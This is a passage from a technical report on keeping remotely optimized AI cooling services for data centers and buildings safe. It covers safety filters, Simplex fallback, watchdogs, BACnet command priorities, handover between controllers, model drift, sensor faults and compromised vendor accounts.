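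The set of recoverable states can also change. If a chiller fails, recovery takes longer, and taking over at 16°C may be too late. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) point out that the original design relies on a model of the undamaged system. They add a monitor that estimates how far the system has departed from that model, and control switches to the backup when the difference becomes too large.

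### Safety filters

A safety filter changes a command as little as safety requires. In its usual form, it solves a small optimization problem every time a command arrives:

choose u to minimize (u − requested command)², so that the plant stays in its safe states

Suppose the load is 800 kW and the service requests 20 kg/s with a setpoint of 8°C. A range limit would accept the command. Simplex would hand the plant to the local rules once the water approached the takeover temperature. A filter using the heat formula would raise the flow to 31.9 kg/s, the smallest flow that removes 800 kW, and leave the setpoint unchanged.

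The smallest change is harder to define when the service gets both values wrong. If it requests 20 kg/s at 10°C, the filter could send 31.9 kg/s at 8°C, or 40 kg/s at about 9.2°C. Which change is smaller depends on how many kilograms per second count as equal to one degree, and an engineer has to decide that in advance.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect filter as one that intervenes if, and only if, the requested action would take the system out of its largest possible set of safe states. Real filters fall short. According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a filter's guarantee assumes that the system starts inside the safe set, so it doesn't apply if the filter is installed in a plant that is already overheating. A filter that switches to a backup controller at the boundary can also switch back and forth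 repeatedly if the main controller keeps pushing towards the boundary, which could make a cooling plant repeatedly start and stop a chiller.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a filter needs fresh estimates of the system's state, with justified bounds on their error, and a correction that is physically possible. At a load of 1,100 kW, no permitted combination in the example removes enough heat, so the optimization has no solution. The filter then needs a fallback, such as running everything at maximum and raising an alarm.

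### Recent work in buildings and cooling

Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility*, apply a filter to a heat pump. The electricity grid operator sometimes asks for the building's energy use to be reduced during a certain period. The filter divides the remaining energy budget by the remaining time to get the average power the building can use, then adjusts the learned controller's valve command accordingly. With 6 kWh left and three hours to go, the average is 2 kW.

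They tested it in a simulation based on data from an apartment in a Swiss research building. The building met every request from the grid operator, and its energy use and costs were up to 50% lower than under a rule-based controller. The filter guaranteed that the building stayed within its energy budget, but room temperatures went outside the comfort range slightly more often than with the learned controller alone.

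Ali and colleagues' hotel system has several parts of a Simplex design, including safety logic with no learned parameters and a rule-based fallback. The safety logic takes control from the learned program if the program's measured violation rate reaches 60%. Like the automatic hand-back in the Trane trials, this rule reacts to violations, whereas Simplex switches early enough to prevent them. The learned valve controller has run only in shadow mode, in which the system logs its commands for 104 units without carrying them out, so nobody knows yet how the safety logic affects comfort or energy use in a working hotel.

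In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026), Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues check the controller before installation. They train a neural network to control several rooms, then calculate how sharply its output can change with its input, and use this to prove that the temperatures stay within their limits, with a margin of 2.003°C. The proof covers only that trained network. Google's software in the Trane trials retrained every day, so it would have needed a new proof every day. Hobbs and colleagues say a major advantage of checking commands from outside the main controller is that engineers don't have to verify the check again when that controller changes.

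For data centers, *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) proposes a filter that uses a thermodynamic model of the facility to correct a learning program's actions. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, describes a program that developers first trained to imitate existing control and whose actions they then corrected. This program had far fewer temperature violations than one that only received penalties for them during training. With penalties, a program learns to avoid violations on average, but *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), another review, notes that they give no hard guarantee at any single step.

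Much of this work is still some way from use in a running plant. *LC-Opt* (2025), a paper on a simulated test environment for liquid cooling, describes a path to deployment in which developers build the protective logic in simulation, test it with real control hardware, and then run it in shadow mode in a data center before it controls anything.

### Can a service still do harm if the plant checks every command?

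Checking every command locally at the plant prevents the remote service from causing harm only if the limits and sensor readings are correct, the check is independent of the service's model, and any harm can be detected from a single command.

#### The limits

Facility managers can usually tell whether a situation breaks a rule when they see it. Writing all the rules down in advance is much harder, and the managers at the Trane sites had never had to do it. Some sensors also reported in different units from the limits, so a limit of 45 meant for Fahrenheit could be checked against a reading in Celsius.

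Luo and colleagues mostly describe limits that were too tight, perhaps because these are easier to notice. Such limits left the software with no valid commands, or blocked it from doing things that the older rules did routinely. A limit that is too loose causes no trouble until the software, or a fault, produces a command that the limit should have blocked. The trials are therefore weak evidence of how many limits were too loose.

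#### The sensors

The local check and the remote service often read the same sensors, so one fault can cause errors in both. Suppose the sensor on the returning water reads 2 K too high, so both systems receive 14°C when the water is at 12°C. With a setpoint of 8°C and a flow of 32 kg/s, the heat formula gives 804 kW, enough for a load of 800 kW, but the real figure is 536 kW. The service sends the inadequate command and the local check approves it, because both use the same wrong temperature.

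At the Trane sites, the team found sensors that had stuck at one value, jumped suddenly or drifted out of calibration. In one case, a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the one in the shared supply pipe. The software learned to send the chiller a setpoint of 47°F, which produced a pipe reading of 45°F, the limit. This saved energy without exceeding the limit if the pipe sensor was accurate, but if that sensor was faulty, the water was at 47°F and a check on the pipe temperature would have missed the problem.

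The hotel system has five gates against bad readings, but they are meant to stop those readings from corrupting the forecasting model as it learns. A wrong value within the plausible range can still get through. Simplex doesn't solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues designed their version to handle physical failures, but they explicitly assume that no sensor or actuator fails.

Checking a reading against a second source of information helps more than checking the same reading twice. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a power meter can show the load without a water sensor. When only one chiller is running, the temperature at its outlet should match the temperature in the shared pipe. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), on robot control, presents a fallback that uses the last accurate estimate and whatever partial information remains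 when the main readings become unreliable.

#### Independence from the model

In the Trane trials, the same ten networks predicted both the energy use and whether a command would break the limits. Disagreement among them gave some warning of errors, but they had all learned from the same data and could make the same mistake. If all ten predict 44.5°F, the margin for uncertainty is close to zero and the command passes, even if the water then reaches 46.5°F. The BMS also ran its own safety checks independently of the networks, but Luo and colleagues do not describe what those checks covered.

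*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that copies of a system can share the same design faults, and that using different algorithms or sensors reduces this risk. Google's two-layer verification follows this principle as long as the operators' list in the plant is not a copy of the one in the cloud.

An on-site check is not necessarily independent of the cloud. If a vendor manages the gateway and updates its limits from the same cloud that supplies the model, one bad update could change both the limits and the model. A range limit set in the BMS, under a password the vendor doesn't have, is cruder but protects better against that mistake.

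#### A series of commands

A valve can go from fully open to shut in ten cycles, or less than an hour, without any step exceeding the hotel's limit of ten points per cycle. A service can also wear out equipment by switching it on and off within its permitted range, so the Trane sites limited how often a chiller could start or stop. Model drift can produce a long run of slightly wrong commands that no limit on a single step will catch.

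Harm can also come from a command that doesn't change. At a load of 400 kW, a flow of 20 kg/s with a setpoint of 8°C removes 502 kW and passes every check. If the load rises to 800 kW during the afternoon and the service keeps repeating that command, the range limit still passes it, and the rate limit detects no change. The heat formula would catch the shortfall, but only if the plant recalculates it with the current load. A check that runs only when a new command arrives can miss the problem, so the plant should also run the heat check on a timer.

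### What tight limits cost

Tighter limits would close some of these gaps, but they would also remove choices that produce the savings. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* reports that conservative safety margins in simple rule-based control cause unnecessary running and overcooling when the load is light and the weather mild. Google's software saved the most in these conditions, so strict limits may reduce savings the most then.

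Luo and colleagues compared the software's decisions with those of Trane's rules and found several cases in which the limits had stopped the software from doing something that the rules had done. They relaxed those limits with Trane's help. The trials were too short to measure the effect of each change, so the researchers don't know how much energy this saved.

A more precise check can waste less electricity than a tighter one. To make the earlier example safe at 800 kW with separate limits, the operators would have to fix the setpoint at 8°C and keep the flow at 32 kg/s or more. On a night with a load of 300 kW, the pumps would then move 60% more water than the 20 kg/s the plant needs. In an ideal pump system, power rises with the cube of the flow, so the pumps would use about four times as much electricity. The rule that combines flow, temperature and load avoids this waste, but it makes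 the plant's safety depend on an accurate reading of the load.

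## Losing the connection and handing control back

A check on incoming commands can't detect that the commands have stopped. If a contractor cuts a building's internet line, the chillers keep holding the last setpoints they received. Every value on the operator's screen is within its limits, and the plant may run well for hours. An outage at the cloud host looks the same from inside the building. The plant needs a way to detect that it has lost contact with the service, and a control mode, called the fallback, to enter when that happens.

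### Heartbeats and watchdogs

When a service sends only changes, its silence is ambiguous. A chilled-water setpoint that has stood at 46°F for two hours may still be the best value, or the service may have stopped two hours ago. A heartbeat, which is a small signal that the sender changes at regular intervals even when it has nothing else to send, removes the ambiguity.

VOLTTRON, an open-source platform for controlling building equipment, can send a heartbeat signal. According to VOLTTRON's *Actuator Agent*, the platform writes 1 and 0 in turn to a chosen point in the device, every 60 seconds by default. The alternation matters because, if the signal were always 1, a device that stores the last value it received would still show 1 after the platform stopped.

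A heartbeat has no effect unless someone programs the device to react to it. The documentation says only that the device should "ideally" override VOLTTRON's actions and resume normal operation. According to VOLTTRON's *Platform Driver Agent*, the heartbeat is also optional, and the software doesn't send one if the device's configuration doesn't name a heartbeat point.

The part that reacts is a watchdog, a timer that restarts whenever a fresh message arrives and triggers the fallback if it runs out:

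time now − time of last fresh message > limit → fallback

A watchdog with a short time limit causes false alarms. Suppose a service sends a command every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and the network loses 1% of the messages at random. A watchdog that tripped at the first missed message would hand over control about three times a day. One that waited for three misses in a row would do so about once in ten years. Real losses come in clusters, since one router restart can block several messages, so false handovers would be more frequent than that. Still, three missed cycles, or 15 minutes, is a reasonable limit for such a service.

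Trane uses the same 15 minutes for the link between a chiller and the BMS. According to *Diagnostics*, a chapter of a Trane chiller manual, a chiller that loses contact with the BMS for 15 continuous minutes either runs on local settings or shuts down, depending on a default that Trane's building controller stored earlier in the chiller's memory. Timers inside a machine can be much shorter. Another Trane chiller stops using outside setpoints after its main processor loses contact for 35 to 40 seconds with the module that handles them.

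Each of these timers covers only its own link. If the internet fails while the BMS still communicates with the chiller, the BMS can keep sending 46°F, and each repeat restarts the chiller's timer, so it never trips. The heartbeat therefore has to originate in the remote service and reach the device that runs the watchdog, because a heartbeat generated by the gateway shows only that the gateway works.

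A platform can send heartbeats more often than commands. With a heartbeat every 60 seconds, a plant can detect a lost connection after three misses in three minutes, instead of the 15 minutes it takes with commands sent every five minutes. But a platform can keep sending heartbeats after the optimization program running on it has crashed, so a plant is better off with both a short timer on the heartbeat and a long one on the commands.

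Timestamps are another way to recognize an old command. BACnet, a protocol that much building equipment uses to exchange readings and commands, has a property called Last_Command_Time. ASHRAE (2020), which maintains the standard, defines it as the time when the value, its priority or its source last changed because of a command. Read literally, this definition could make a working service that keeps sending 46°F appear to have stopped, because repeating the same value changes nothing. The property can also make an old command look new. If a gateway stores a setpoint during an outage and delivers it an hour later, the device records the time of delivery.

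A timestamp that the service adds when it computes the setpoint avoids both problems, as long as the clocks agree. If the service's clock runs ten minutes ahead of the plant's, a 15-minute limit accepts commands up to 25 minutes old. Plant clocks do fail, and the Trane manual includes a diagnostic for a chiller clock that has stopped.

### Readings go out but no commands come in

A connection can also fail in one direction. In the Automata Controls design, one request posts readings and another fetches commands. If the second fails, perhaps because of an expired password, the first may keep working. The vendor's dashboard then shows fresh readings and a healthy site while the plant runs on an old setpoint, so neither the vendor nor the site staff has a reason to call the other.

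The network can be working while the service produces no commands, as sometimes happened in the Trane trials. The watchdog therefore has to time the arrival of usable commands. Outgoing traffic or a connection light on the gateway is poor evidence that the service is controlling the plant.

One remedy is to number each batch of readings and have the service return the number with its command. If the plant has just sent batch 1,841 and the latest command carries 1,838, the service worked from readings three cycles old. This catches a failure in either direction and doesn't depend on clocks.

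The service can read back the setpoint that the equipment is using. Trane's *Symbio 800 Integration Points List* (2024) lists separate points for a chiller's active setpoint, external setpoint and front-panel setpoint. If the service has sent 46°F and the active setpoint stays at 44°F, something in the building has overridden the command.

### Hold, default or local rules

When the watchdog runs out, the plant can hold the last setpoints, go to fixed values or return to its own sequence of operations.

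Holding the last setpoints causes no disturbance, so it is the natural choice for short gaps. ASHRAE's pump controls do this when the building network fails. It becomes riskier as conditions change. If the service left one 500 kW chiller running on a quiet night and the load reaches 800 kW in the morning, the chiller will be 300 kW short even at full output, though its temperature setpoint may still be right. Holding the temperature setpoint lets the chiller's control loop follow the load up to the chiller's capacity, but holding the number of running chillers fixes that capacity.

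Fixed values, such as chilled water at 42°F with every chiller running, are easy to program and test, but they waste energy at light loads. The safe choice also depends on the facility. Shutting down, one of the two options in the Trane manual, may suit an empty office, but in a data center a network fault would then stop the cooling.

The sequence of operations takes more effort to maintain, because it needs working sensors and correct programming, and it may have gone months without running the plant. But it responds to the load, so in the example it would start the second chiller as the load rose, which a held command cannot do. For a plant that has to keep cooling, the best arrangement is probably to hold the last setpoints until the watchdog runs out, then return to the sequence, and use the fixed values only if the sequence also fails.

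### The BACnet priority array

Many plants already have a way to choose among commands from several sources. ASHRAE (2025) quotes the rules in an official interpretation of the BACnet standard. Each commandable value, such as a chiller setpoint, has a priority array of 16 slots, ranked from slot 1 (highest priority) to slot 16 (lowest). A sender writes its command into one slot, and the equipment uses the value in the highest-priority slot that isn't empty. To withdraw, or "relinquish", a command, the sender writes "Null", meaning no value, into the same slot. If all 16 slots are empty, the equipment uses a stored value called the relinquish default (OPC Foundation, *Command Prioritization*).

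The slots have conventional uses. Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels*, one manufacturer's list, gives slot 1 to manual life safety, 5 to critical equipment control, 8 to an operator's override and 15 to schedules. Suppose a plant assigns slot 10 to the remote service and slot 15 to the sequence, and sets the relinquish default to 42°F.

| Situation | Slot 8: operator | Slot 10: remote service | Slot 15: sequence | Setpoint in force |
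|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Null | 46°F | 44°F | 46°F |
| Operator steps in | 43°F | 46°F | 44°F | 43°F |
| Service relinquishes | Null | Null | 44°F | 44°F |
| Sequence has relinquished too | Null | Null | Null | 42°F |
| Connection lost | Null | 46°F | 44°F | 46°F |

The last row is the dangerous case. The rules that ASHRAE quotes contain no expiry time, so the 46°F stays in slot 10 after the sender disconnects. The service can't withdraw it because that requires sending a message over the failed connection. Something on site, such as the gateway or the BMS, has to write Null into slot 10 when the watchdog times out. BACnet's Command_Time_Array records a command time for each slot, so a program in the BMS could compare the time for slot 10 with the clock and clear the slot after 15 minutes.

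People also leave commands behind. According to Schneider Electric's *Points are not responding to Plain English program control* (2018), a value that an operator changes on a screen in one of its systems goes into slot 8 by default, while control programs write to slot 10. The operator's value blocks the program until someone relinquishes it or a command of equal or higher priority replaces it. It would also block a remote service that writes to slot 10, because the device would accept the service's commands into the slot without acting on them.

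Handing control back also depends on which slot the service uses. VOLTTRON's *BACnet Driver* writes to slot 16 unless the configuration names another, and by default it refuses to write to slots 1 to 7, to protect the safety functions there. Other programs also write to slot 16 if they don't specify a priority. If the sequence and the service share it, the later command replaces the earlier one. When the service then relinquishes the slot, it is left empty, and the plant drops to the relinquish default until the sequence writes again.

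A restart can clear an abandoned command. Chipkin's *BACnet*, a supplier's support page, says that every slot returns to Null when a device restarts. A restart also removes commands that should have stayed, and Schneider Electric's *Is there a setting that will retransmit a BACnet point* covers points that come back online at the controller's default values. It recommends rewriting each value periodically, for example every ten minutes. Unless the system checks the age of the original command, this rewriting would put an abandoned 46°F back into slot 10 and keep restarting the chiller's 15-minute timer.

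Some equipment can bypass the BACnet priority array. According to *Priority assignment*, part of a chiller manual, BACnet priorities apply only when the chiller is in network mode. In local mode, the chiller uses the value set by its own controller, so staff at the machine can keep it cooling regardless of what is in the array.

### Handing over without a jump

Writing Null into slot 10 changes the setpoint from 46°F to the sequence's value in a single step. If that value is 44°F, the chiller only has to cool the water by two degrees. But ASHRAE's model sequence raises its setpoint by 0.75°F every five minutes while few air-handling units request colder water. If it runs in the background while the service holds the water at 46°F, and that is cold enough that the units make no requests, the background setpoint climbs from 46°F to its 60°F ceiling in about 95 minutes. The handover would then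 let the water warm by up to 14°F, unless someone has programmed it otherwise.

Bumpless transfer prepares the incoming controller so that its first command is close to the outgoing controller's last. For the sequence, this means copying the current setpoint into its memory every cycle. At the handover, the sequence starts from 46°F and moves up or down in its usual small steps.

Feedback loops have the same problem, because most of them add up past errors. Suppose a remote service holds the blending valve from the earlier example at 58% and leaves the water half a degree too warm. A local controller running the gentle rule in the background adds one percentage point every ten seconds. After seven minutes its output has reached 100%, and a sudden handover would open the valve fully.

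The incremental form of PID control avoids this. Vakhnovskyi (2026), in *IOGRUCloud*, a paper on a climate-control platform for indoor farms, gives it as:

Δu(k) = K_p [e(k) − e(k−1)] + K_i e(k) + K_d [e(k) − 2e(k−1) + e(k−2)]

u(k) = u(k−1) + Δu(k)

Here e is the error at each step, u is the command, and the three K values are tuning constants. The controller computes only the change in the command and adds it to the previous command. If u(k−1) is the valve's actual last position, regardless of what set it, the first local command in the example is 58% plus one percentage point, or 59%.

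The number of machines running can't change gradually. If the service had two chillers running where the sequence would choose one, the sequence should take over both and apply its own rules and delays before stopping either. Smooth transfer was one of the safety mechanisms in Google's 2018 system. The Trane researchers discarded the first two hours of data after every handover, which suggests that a cooling plant can take that long to settle.

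### A controller that fades from cloud to local

Skarin, Eker and colleagues (2019), in *An assisting Model Predictive Controller approach to Control over the Cloud*, built the handover into the controller. They tested it in a simulation of a ball rolling on a tilting beam. The controller sets the voltage of the motor that tilts the beam, and must move the ball quickly to a target near one end without letting it fall off.

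The local part is a linear quadratic regulator, which calculates the voltage by multiplying the current state of the system by fixed numbers. This takes almost no computing power, but it ignores limits such as the end of the beam. With the full range of target positions, the ball overshot and would have fallen off. When the researchers restricted how far the target could be from the ball, the ball stayed on but moved more slowly.

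The cloud controller uses model predictive control, which plans a series of future commands with a model of the system and stays within the limits at every step. If the horizon, the number of steps in the plan, is too short, there may be no acceptable solution, but a longer horizon takes longer to compute. At each cycle, the local controller requests plans with horizons from 6 to 22 steps. The cloud computes them in parallel, and the local controller uses the shortest valid plan that arrives in time. The system runs at 20 cycles per second, so a plan has to arrive within 50 milliseconds.

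#### Why an immediate switch breaks the limits

The cloud controller can send the ball fast towards the end of the beam because its plan includes the braking. Every plan must end in a state from which the local regulator can stay within the limits, but the states along the way don't have to meet that condition. If the connection drops halfway through and the regulator takes over at once, it starts from a position and speed it can't handle. Skarin and colleagues give a small two-variable example in which switching immediately violates the limits. A Simplex backup that takes over too late fails in the same way.

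The local controller could instead carry out the rest of the last plan, since each reply contains the whole series. But the plan relies on the model, with no new measurements to correct it. In the same example, an error of about 2.7% in one number in the model was enough to push the system off its planned path.

Skarin and colleagues combine the two:

u_k = β(k) × local command + (1 − β(k)) × cloud command, with β between 0 and 1

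When a fresh plan arrives, β, the local regulator's share of the command, is small and the cloud command dominates. If no plan arrives, the controller takes the next command from the stored plan and increases β, until the local regulator alone sets the command. Suppose the stored plan calls for 1 volt and the local regulator for 4. With β at 0.1 the motor gets 1.3 volts, at 0.5 it gets 2.5, and at 1 it gets 4. The stored plan accounts for the system's limits during the first steps, and the local regulator corrects the growing errors. The researchers state that this still doesn't guarantee that the system stays within its limits.

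#### The simulated results

In one run, the researchers cut the connection for 1.8 seconds, or 36 cycles. The longest plan has 22 steps and covers only 1.1 seconds, so the local regulator had to work alone for the rest of the cut. The ball stayed on the beam but moved more slowly than with the connection intact. Plans from the cloud controlled 80.5% of the cycles in that run, compared with at least 98.5% in runs without network trouble. These figures imply that the run lasted about ten seconds, so the lower percentage mostly reflects the length of the cut.

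Slow replies did more lasting harm. When network delays made more than 76% of replies arrive too late, the share fell to 75.6%, and the ball responded late to new targets because the controller was still following plans for the old ones. Adding a nearby server with a fixed delay of 40 milliseconds brought the share back to 96.5%.

The simulation had no sensor noise or outside disturbances, and a ball on a beam is much faster and simpler than a cooling plant. The stored plan is the easiest part to apply to a plant. A service that updates setpoints every five minutes could send the next 12 values each time, so the plant would have an hour of commands stored if the connection failed. The blend works for temperatures and flows but not for the number of chillers running, which has to be a whole number.

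Returning to cloud control also needs more care in a building. Skarin's controller goes back as soon as a plan arrives, which is harmless when the controller is setting a voltage. But a link that fails and recovers several times an hour could make a plant start and stop chillers each time. The plant can require several good cycles in a row before it accepts remote commands again, and local timers can limit the wear. IOGRUCloud, for instance, keeps a compressor running for at least five minutes and off for at least three.

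### How long the plant can wait

The watchdog's limit makes sense only in relation to the ride-through time, which is how long the plant stays within its temperature limits when cooling falls short. Most of the reserve in a chilled-water plant is in the water itself:

time (s) = mass of water (kg) × 4.186 × permitted warming (K) ÷ shortfall (kW)

If the loop holds 20 cubic metres of water (20,000 kg) and the water can warm by 6 K, it can absorb about 500 MJ. The 6 K is an assumption, but a plausible one. Water that starts at 10°C would reach 16°C, and in the simulations in *Thermal Performance Evaluation of a Data Center Cooling System under Fault Conditions*, the air entering the servers stayed between 18°C and 27°C with chilled water as warm as 17°C.

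| Water | Shortfall | Time to warm 6 K | When a 15-minute watchdog trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m³ | 300 kW | 28 minutes | 13 minutes left |
| 20 m³ | 1 MW | 8 minutes | Water already about 11 K warmer |
| 1 m³ | 1 MW | 25 seconds | Far too late |

In the 300 kW case, the plant kept one 500 kW chiller running while the load rose to 800 kW. In the worst case, the load jumps just after the last command arrives. The watchdog trips 15 minutes later, and the second chiller then has to start. According to Trane, which sells a faster restart feature, a chiller without it takes 15 minutes to reach 80% of capacity after a power outage. If the second 500 kW chiller took that long and its output rose steadily, it would cover the shortfall after about 11 minutes. By then the water would have warmed by about 4.4 K, which is 1.6 K less than the limit allows. Loads usually rise more gradually, so the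 water would usually warm less.

Losing the connection does not by itself stop the chillers, so a 1 MW shortfall needs another cause, such as a large jump in load or a chiller whose stored default is to shut down. In that case, the water would warm by about 2 K before a three-minute heartbeat limit tripped. That leaves some time, though perhaps not enough to restart a chiller.

The formula assumes that all the water warms evenly, but in pipes it doesn't. When the chillers stop, the warm water already in the return pipe passes through them without cooling and flows back to the rooms. Suppose 10 of the 20 cubic metres are on the cold side and the pumps move 40 kg/s. The cold water runs out after about four minutes, and the water behind it is about 6 K warmer at a load of 1 MW. Engineered Systems' *The Heat Is On but the CRACs Are Off* gives a similar range, one to five minutes, for the reserve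 in the supply pipes. Smaller cooling shortfalls warm the water a little on each trip around the loop, so the formula is close for them.

A tank of cold water provides more time. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*, from the engineering consultancy Cundall, describes such tanks as a temporary reserve while chillers are offline or restarting. With the same 6 K temperature difference, an 80 cubic metre tank would add about 33 minutes at 1 MW.

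If the water stops moving, the reserve in it is no use, and the air heats up quickly. Data Center Knowledge's *How Much Time, Once the Cooling Fails?* (2008) reports that all seven chillers at Hosting365, an Irish hosting company, shut down at once. The temperature rose by about 2°C per minute, and within 15 minutes parts of the data center were above 40°C and servers had begun to shut down. A timer on an internet link would not have prevented the chiller failure, but a 15-minute watchdog would have tripped at about the time the servers were shutting down.

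Liquid-cooled systems may have very little reserve. The table gives 25 seconds for a cluster whose coolant loop holds one cubic metre, which is shorter than one 60-second heartbeat interval. A watchdog on the remote link cannot protect such a loop, so the pumps and valves have to respond to local sensors from the start. How long these systems last in practice remains uncertain. ASHRAE has asked researchers to model and measure what happens when liquid cooling loses some or all of its flow, with chips that give off up to 1,000 watts each.

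### Keeping the control logic on site

IOGRUCloud largely avoids the handover by running its control programs in the building. The platform controls temperature, humidity and other conditions in indoor farms, where a long failure can ruin a crop. According to Vakhnovskyi, it ran in more than 30 commercial facilities in eight US states from 2017 to 2024.

Each facility has on-site controllers, typically one for every five to ten growing zones. They run the feedback loops and the neural network that picks the most economical combination of temperature and humidity. They also store copies of the growing recipes, setpoints and learned values, and have hardware watchdogs and interlock logic. The cloud compares facilities, trains models on data from all of them and tests recipe changes in simulation. It can also shift energy use to cheaper hours.

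Vakhnovskyi reports that network and cloud failures were frequent, but that facilities kept operating normally when they lost the internet for hours or days. He judged the cloud valuable for optimization but not for real-time control. In this design, an outage cuts off new models and comparisons between sites, but the controllers keep using what they already have, so there is no old remote command to clear or second controller to bring in.

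The evidence for this covers a long period but is limited. Vakhnovskyi, the paper's only author, founded the company that sells the platform and is its chief technology officer. He doesn't report how many outages occurred, or the temperatures and energy use during them, so readers can't tell how closely operation during an outage matched operation on an ordinary day. His other results, including 30% to 38% less energy for heating and cooling, come from comparing each facility before and after installation, without a control group.

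The arrangement also requires controllers powerful enough to run the optimization, and someone has to maintain them at every site. Vakhnovskyi says that individual components failed regularly, but that backup sensors and on-site failsafe modes allowed the platform to meet its target of 99.9% uptime. The main problem was sensor drift, which a working internet connection does not fix.

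## Wrong commands from a service that is still running

A watchdog does not trip while the service keeps sending wrong commands on time. Each command falls within its permitted range and changes the setpoint by a permitted step. Meanwhile, the plant gets warmer or uses more electricity than it should, and the operators' screens show a working connection.

As of October 2026, there appears to be no public report of an AI cooling service sending harmful setpoints to a plant. That is weak evidence of safety, because operators seldom publish near misses, and a service that slowly wastes electricity causes no outage to report. In the Trane trials, Luo and colleagues found some of the bad sensor data only after the plant had dropped out of AI control, but they report no damage.

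There are public examples of ordinary cooling controls failing, though. In *Data Center Controls Reliability*, Stein and Gill (2018) write that in their experience as consulting engineers, poor controls cause more major cooling failures in data centers than broken machines do. In October 2023, a contractor upgrading a system at an Equinix data center in Singapore mistakenly sent a signal to close the valves on the chilled-water buffer tanks. Nobody had broken in, and the network was working. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Equinix blames Singapore outage on third party contractor*, some halls overheated, and the outage brought down banking services at DBS and Citibank.

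### Model drift

Chillers lose capacity and efficiency over months or years as minerals, dirt and biofilm build up on their heat exchangers. Cleaning restores the efficiency at once. Luo and colleagues point out that a model trained before either change will make wrong predictions afterwards. New servers or tenants can also cause wrong predictions by creating loads that were rare in the training data.

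Suppose a service has learned that one chiller can remove 500 kW, but fouling has cut that to 450 kW. At a load of 480 kW, the service runs only one chiller, with a flow of 20 kg/s and a setpoint of 8°C. With water returning at 14°C, the heat formula from the local check gives 502 kW, so the command passes. But the chiller can cool the water only to about 8.6°C, and the 30 kW it fails to remove warms a 20,000 kg loop by about 1.3°C an hour. The service receives the higher readings, but its model still predicts that one chiller will bring the temperature down.

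The local check then becomes more misleading as the plant heats up. When the returning water reaches 16°C, the formula gives 670 kW, because it assumes the chiller still delivers water at 8°C. If it used the measured supply temperature instead of the setpoint, the formula would give the 450 kW that the chiller is actually removing.

Drift shows up as a gap between predicted and measured temperatures that keeps the same sign and grows. Cleaning the chiller produces a gap in the other direction. The model then underestimates the chiller's capacity, so the service may run a second chiller unnecessarily, which wastes energy but doesn't make anything too warm.

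Daily retraining, as in the Trane trials, adapts a model to a sudden change only gradually. A month of five-minute readings contains 8,640 examples, and the first day after the change supplies 288 of them, about 3%. Retraining can also hide a slow decline. If the model adapts every night to a chiller that is slowly fouling, its predictions stay accurate while the plant's electricity use climbs. Comparison with an unchanged copy of an older model would expose the decline.

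### A faulty sensor

An accurate model can still produce a bad command if one of its inputs is wrong, and a local check that reads the same sensor will miss the error. If a supply-water sensor sticks at 43°F and the limit is 45°F, a service optimizing for energy savings could raise the setpoint, and the local check would still read 43°F after the water warmed past the limit.

That lack of movement suggests a faulty sensor, because a real water temperature always varies a little and responds when the chiller's setpoint changes. Deliberate experiments like those in the Trane trials could therefore test the sensors as well as the model. A sudden jump in one reading while nearby readings stay steady is also suspicious.

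When a reading was missing from the latest five-minute window, the Trane software used a recent earlier value instead, going back no further than a configurable limit. This works for a brief gap, but if the limit is too long, the service controls the plant from old readings, as it would if the connection failed in one direction.

Repairing a sensor can also lead to wrong commands. The Trane software had learned to offset a 2°F sensor error by setting a chiller to 47°F. If that sensor had been recalibrated, the chiller would have put 47°F water in the shared pipe, two degrees over the limit, until the model learned the new relationship. Technicians should therefore record every calibration, and the site should return to its local rules until someone has checked the model against the new readings.

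Stein and Gill argue that cooling controls must detect and respond to the failure or degradation of any sensor. With three sensors at an important point, the controller can use the middle reading, so if they read 43.0°F, 43.2°F and 47.0°F, it uses 43.2°F. This protects against one bad sensor, but not against a technician who calibrates all three wrongly.

### A bad software or model update

An update can break a working service through an error in the code, the new model or the list that links values to equipment. For example, on a cool night the service might call for 44°F water from a chiller and 50°F water from the cooling tower. If an update swapped the two labels, both values would still pass the range limits at one of the Trane sites, and the chilled water would end up six degrees too warm. A rate limit would only slow the change.

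Errors from a bad update usually start at a definite time, which makes them easier to trace than errors from drift. The plant needs its own record of which software and model version sent each command. Without one, an operator who sees the water warming on Tuesday can't tell whether the vendor changed something on Monday night.

Some faults take longer to appear. In December 2015, Nest, a Google-owned maker of internet-connected thermostats, sent out an update that drained some devices' batteries and left them unresponsive and unable to control the heating. The company's co-founder said the bug took about two weeks to show, according to The Register's *Nest thermostat owners out in the cold after software update cockup* (2016). By then, few customers would have connected a cold house with the update.

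Vendors can test a new model in shadow mode and compare its choices with those of the old model. The comparison would catch the swapped labels if the test covers the whole path to the plant's equipment list. Shadow mode can't show how the plant would respond to a command that nobody carried out.

### A compromised vendor account

An intruder who takes over a vendor's account can send commands through the same connection, in the same format and at the same times as the service. Encryption only protects commands in transit, so it doesn't stop these, and neither does an outbound-only gateway. CISA warns that intruders can manipulate models and deployment software, so the wrong commands may come from the vendor's own program.

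Știrile ProTV's *Parola care ar fi permis hackerilor să saboteze frigiderele din supermarketurile*, a Romanian news report based on Spanish coverage, describes attackers who remotely changed the settings of cooling equipment in French supermarkets, raising temperatures up to 50 degrees. A security specialist quoted in the report attributes the incident to several basic protections failing at once. Nobody has confirmed how the attackers got in, and the report doesn't mention an AI service.

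The best sign that an intruder is sending commands is a mismatch between the plant's log of every command it receives and the vendor's separate log of every command its model computes. A command that appears only in the plant's log didn't come from the model. The comparison fails if the intruder has altered the model or can edit both logs. Changes to limits, new user accounts and updates outside the agreed hours are also warning signs, and staff should confirm them by phone instead of through the vendor's dashboard.

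The limits in the BMS matter most here, provided that the vendor's account can't change them. They cap the damage any one command can do while the staff work out what is happening, but an intruder can still waste energy or wear out equipment.

### Detecting slow harm

The simplest test compares the temperature the service predicted with the one the plant measured:

difference = measured temperature − predicted temperature

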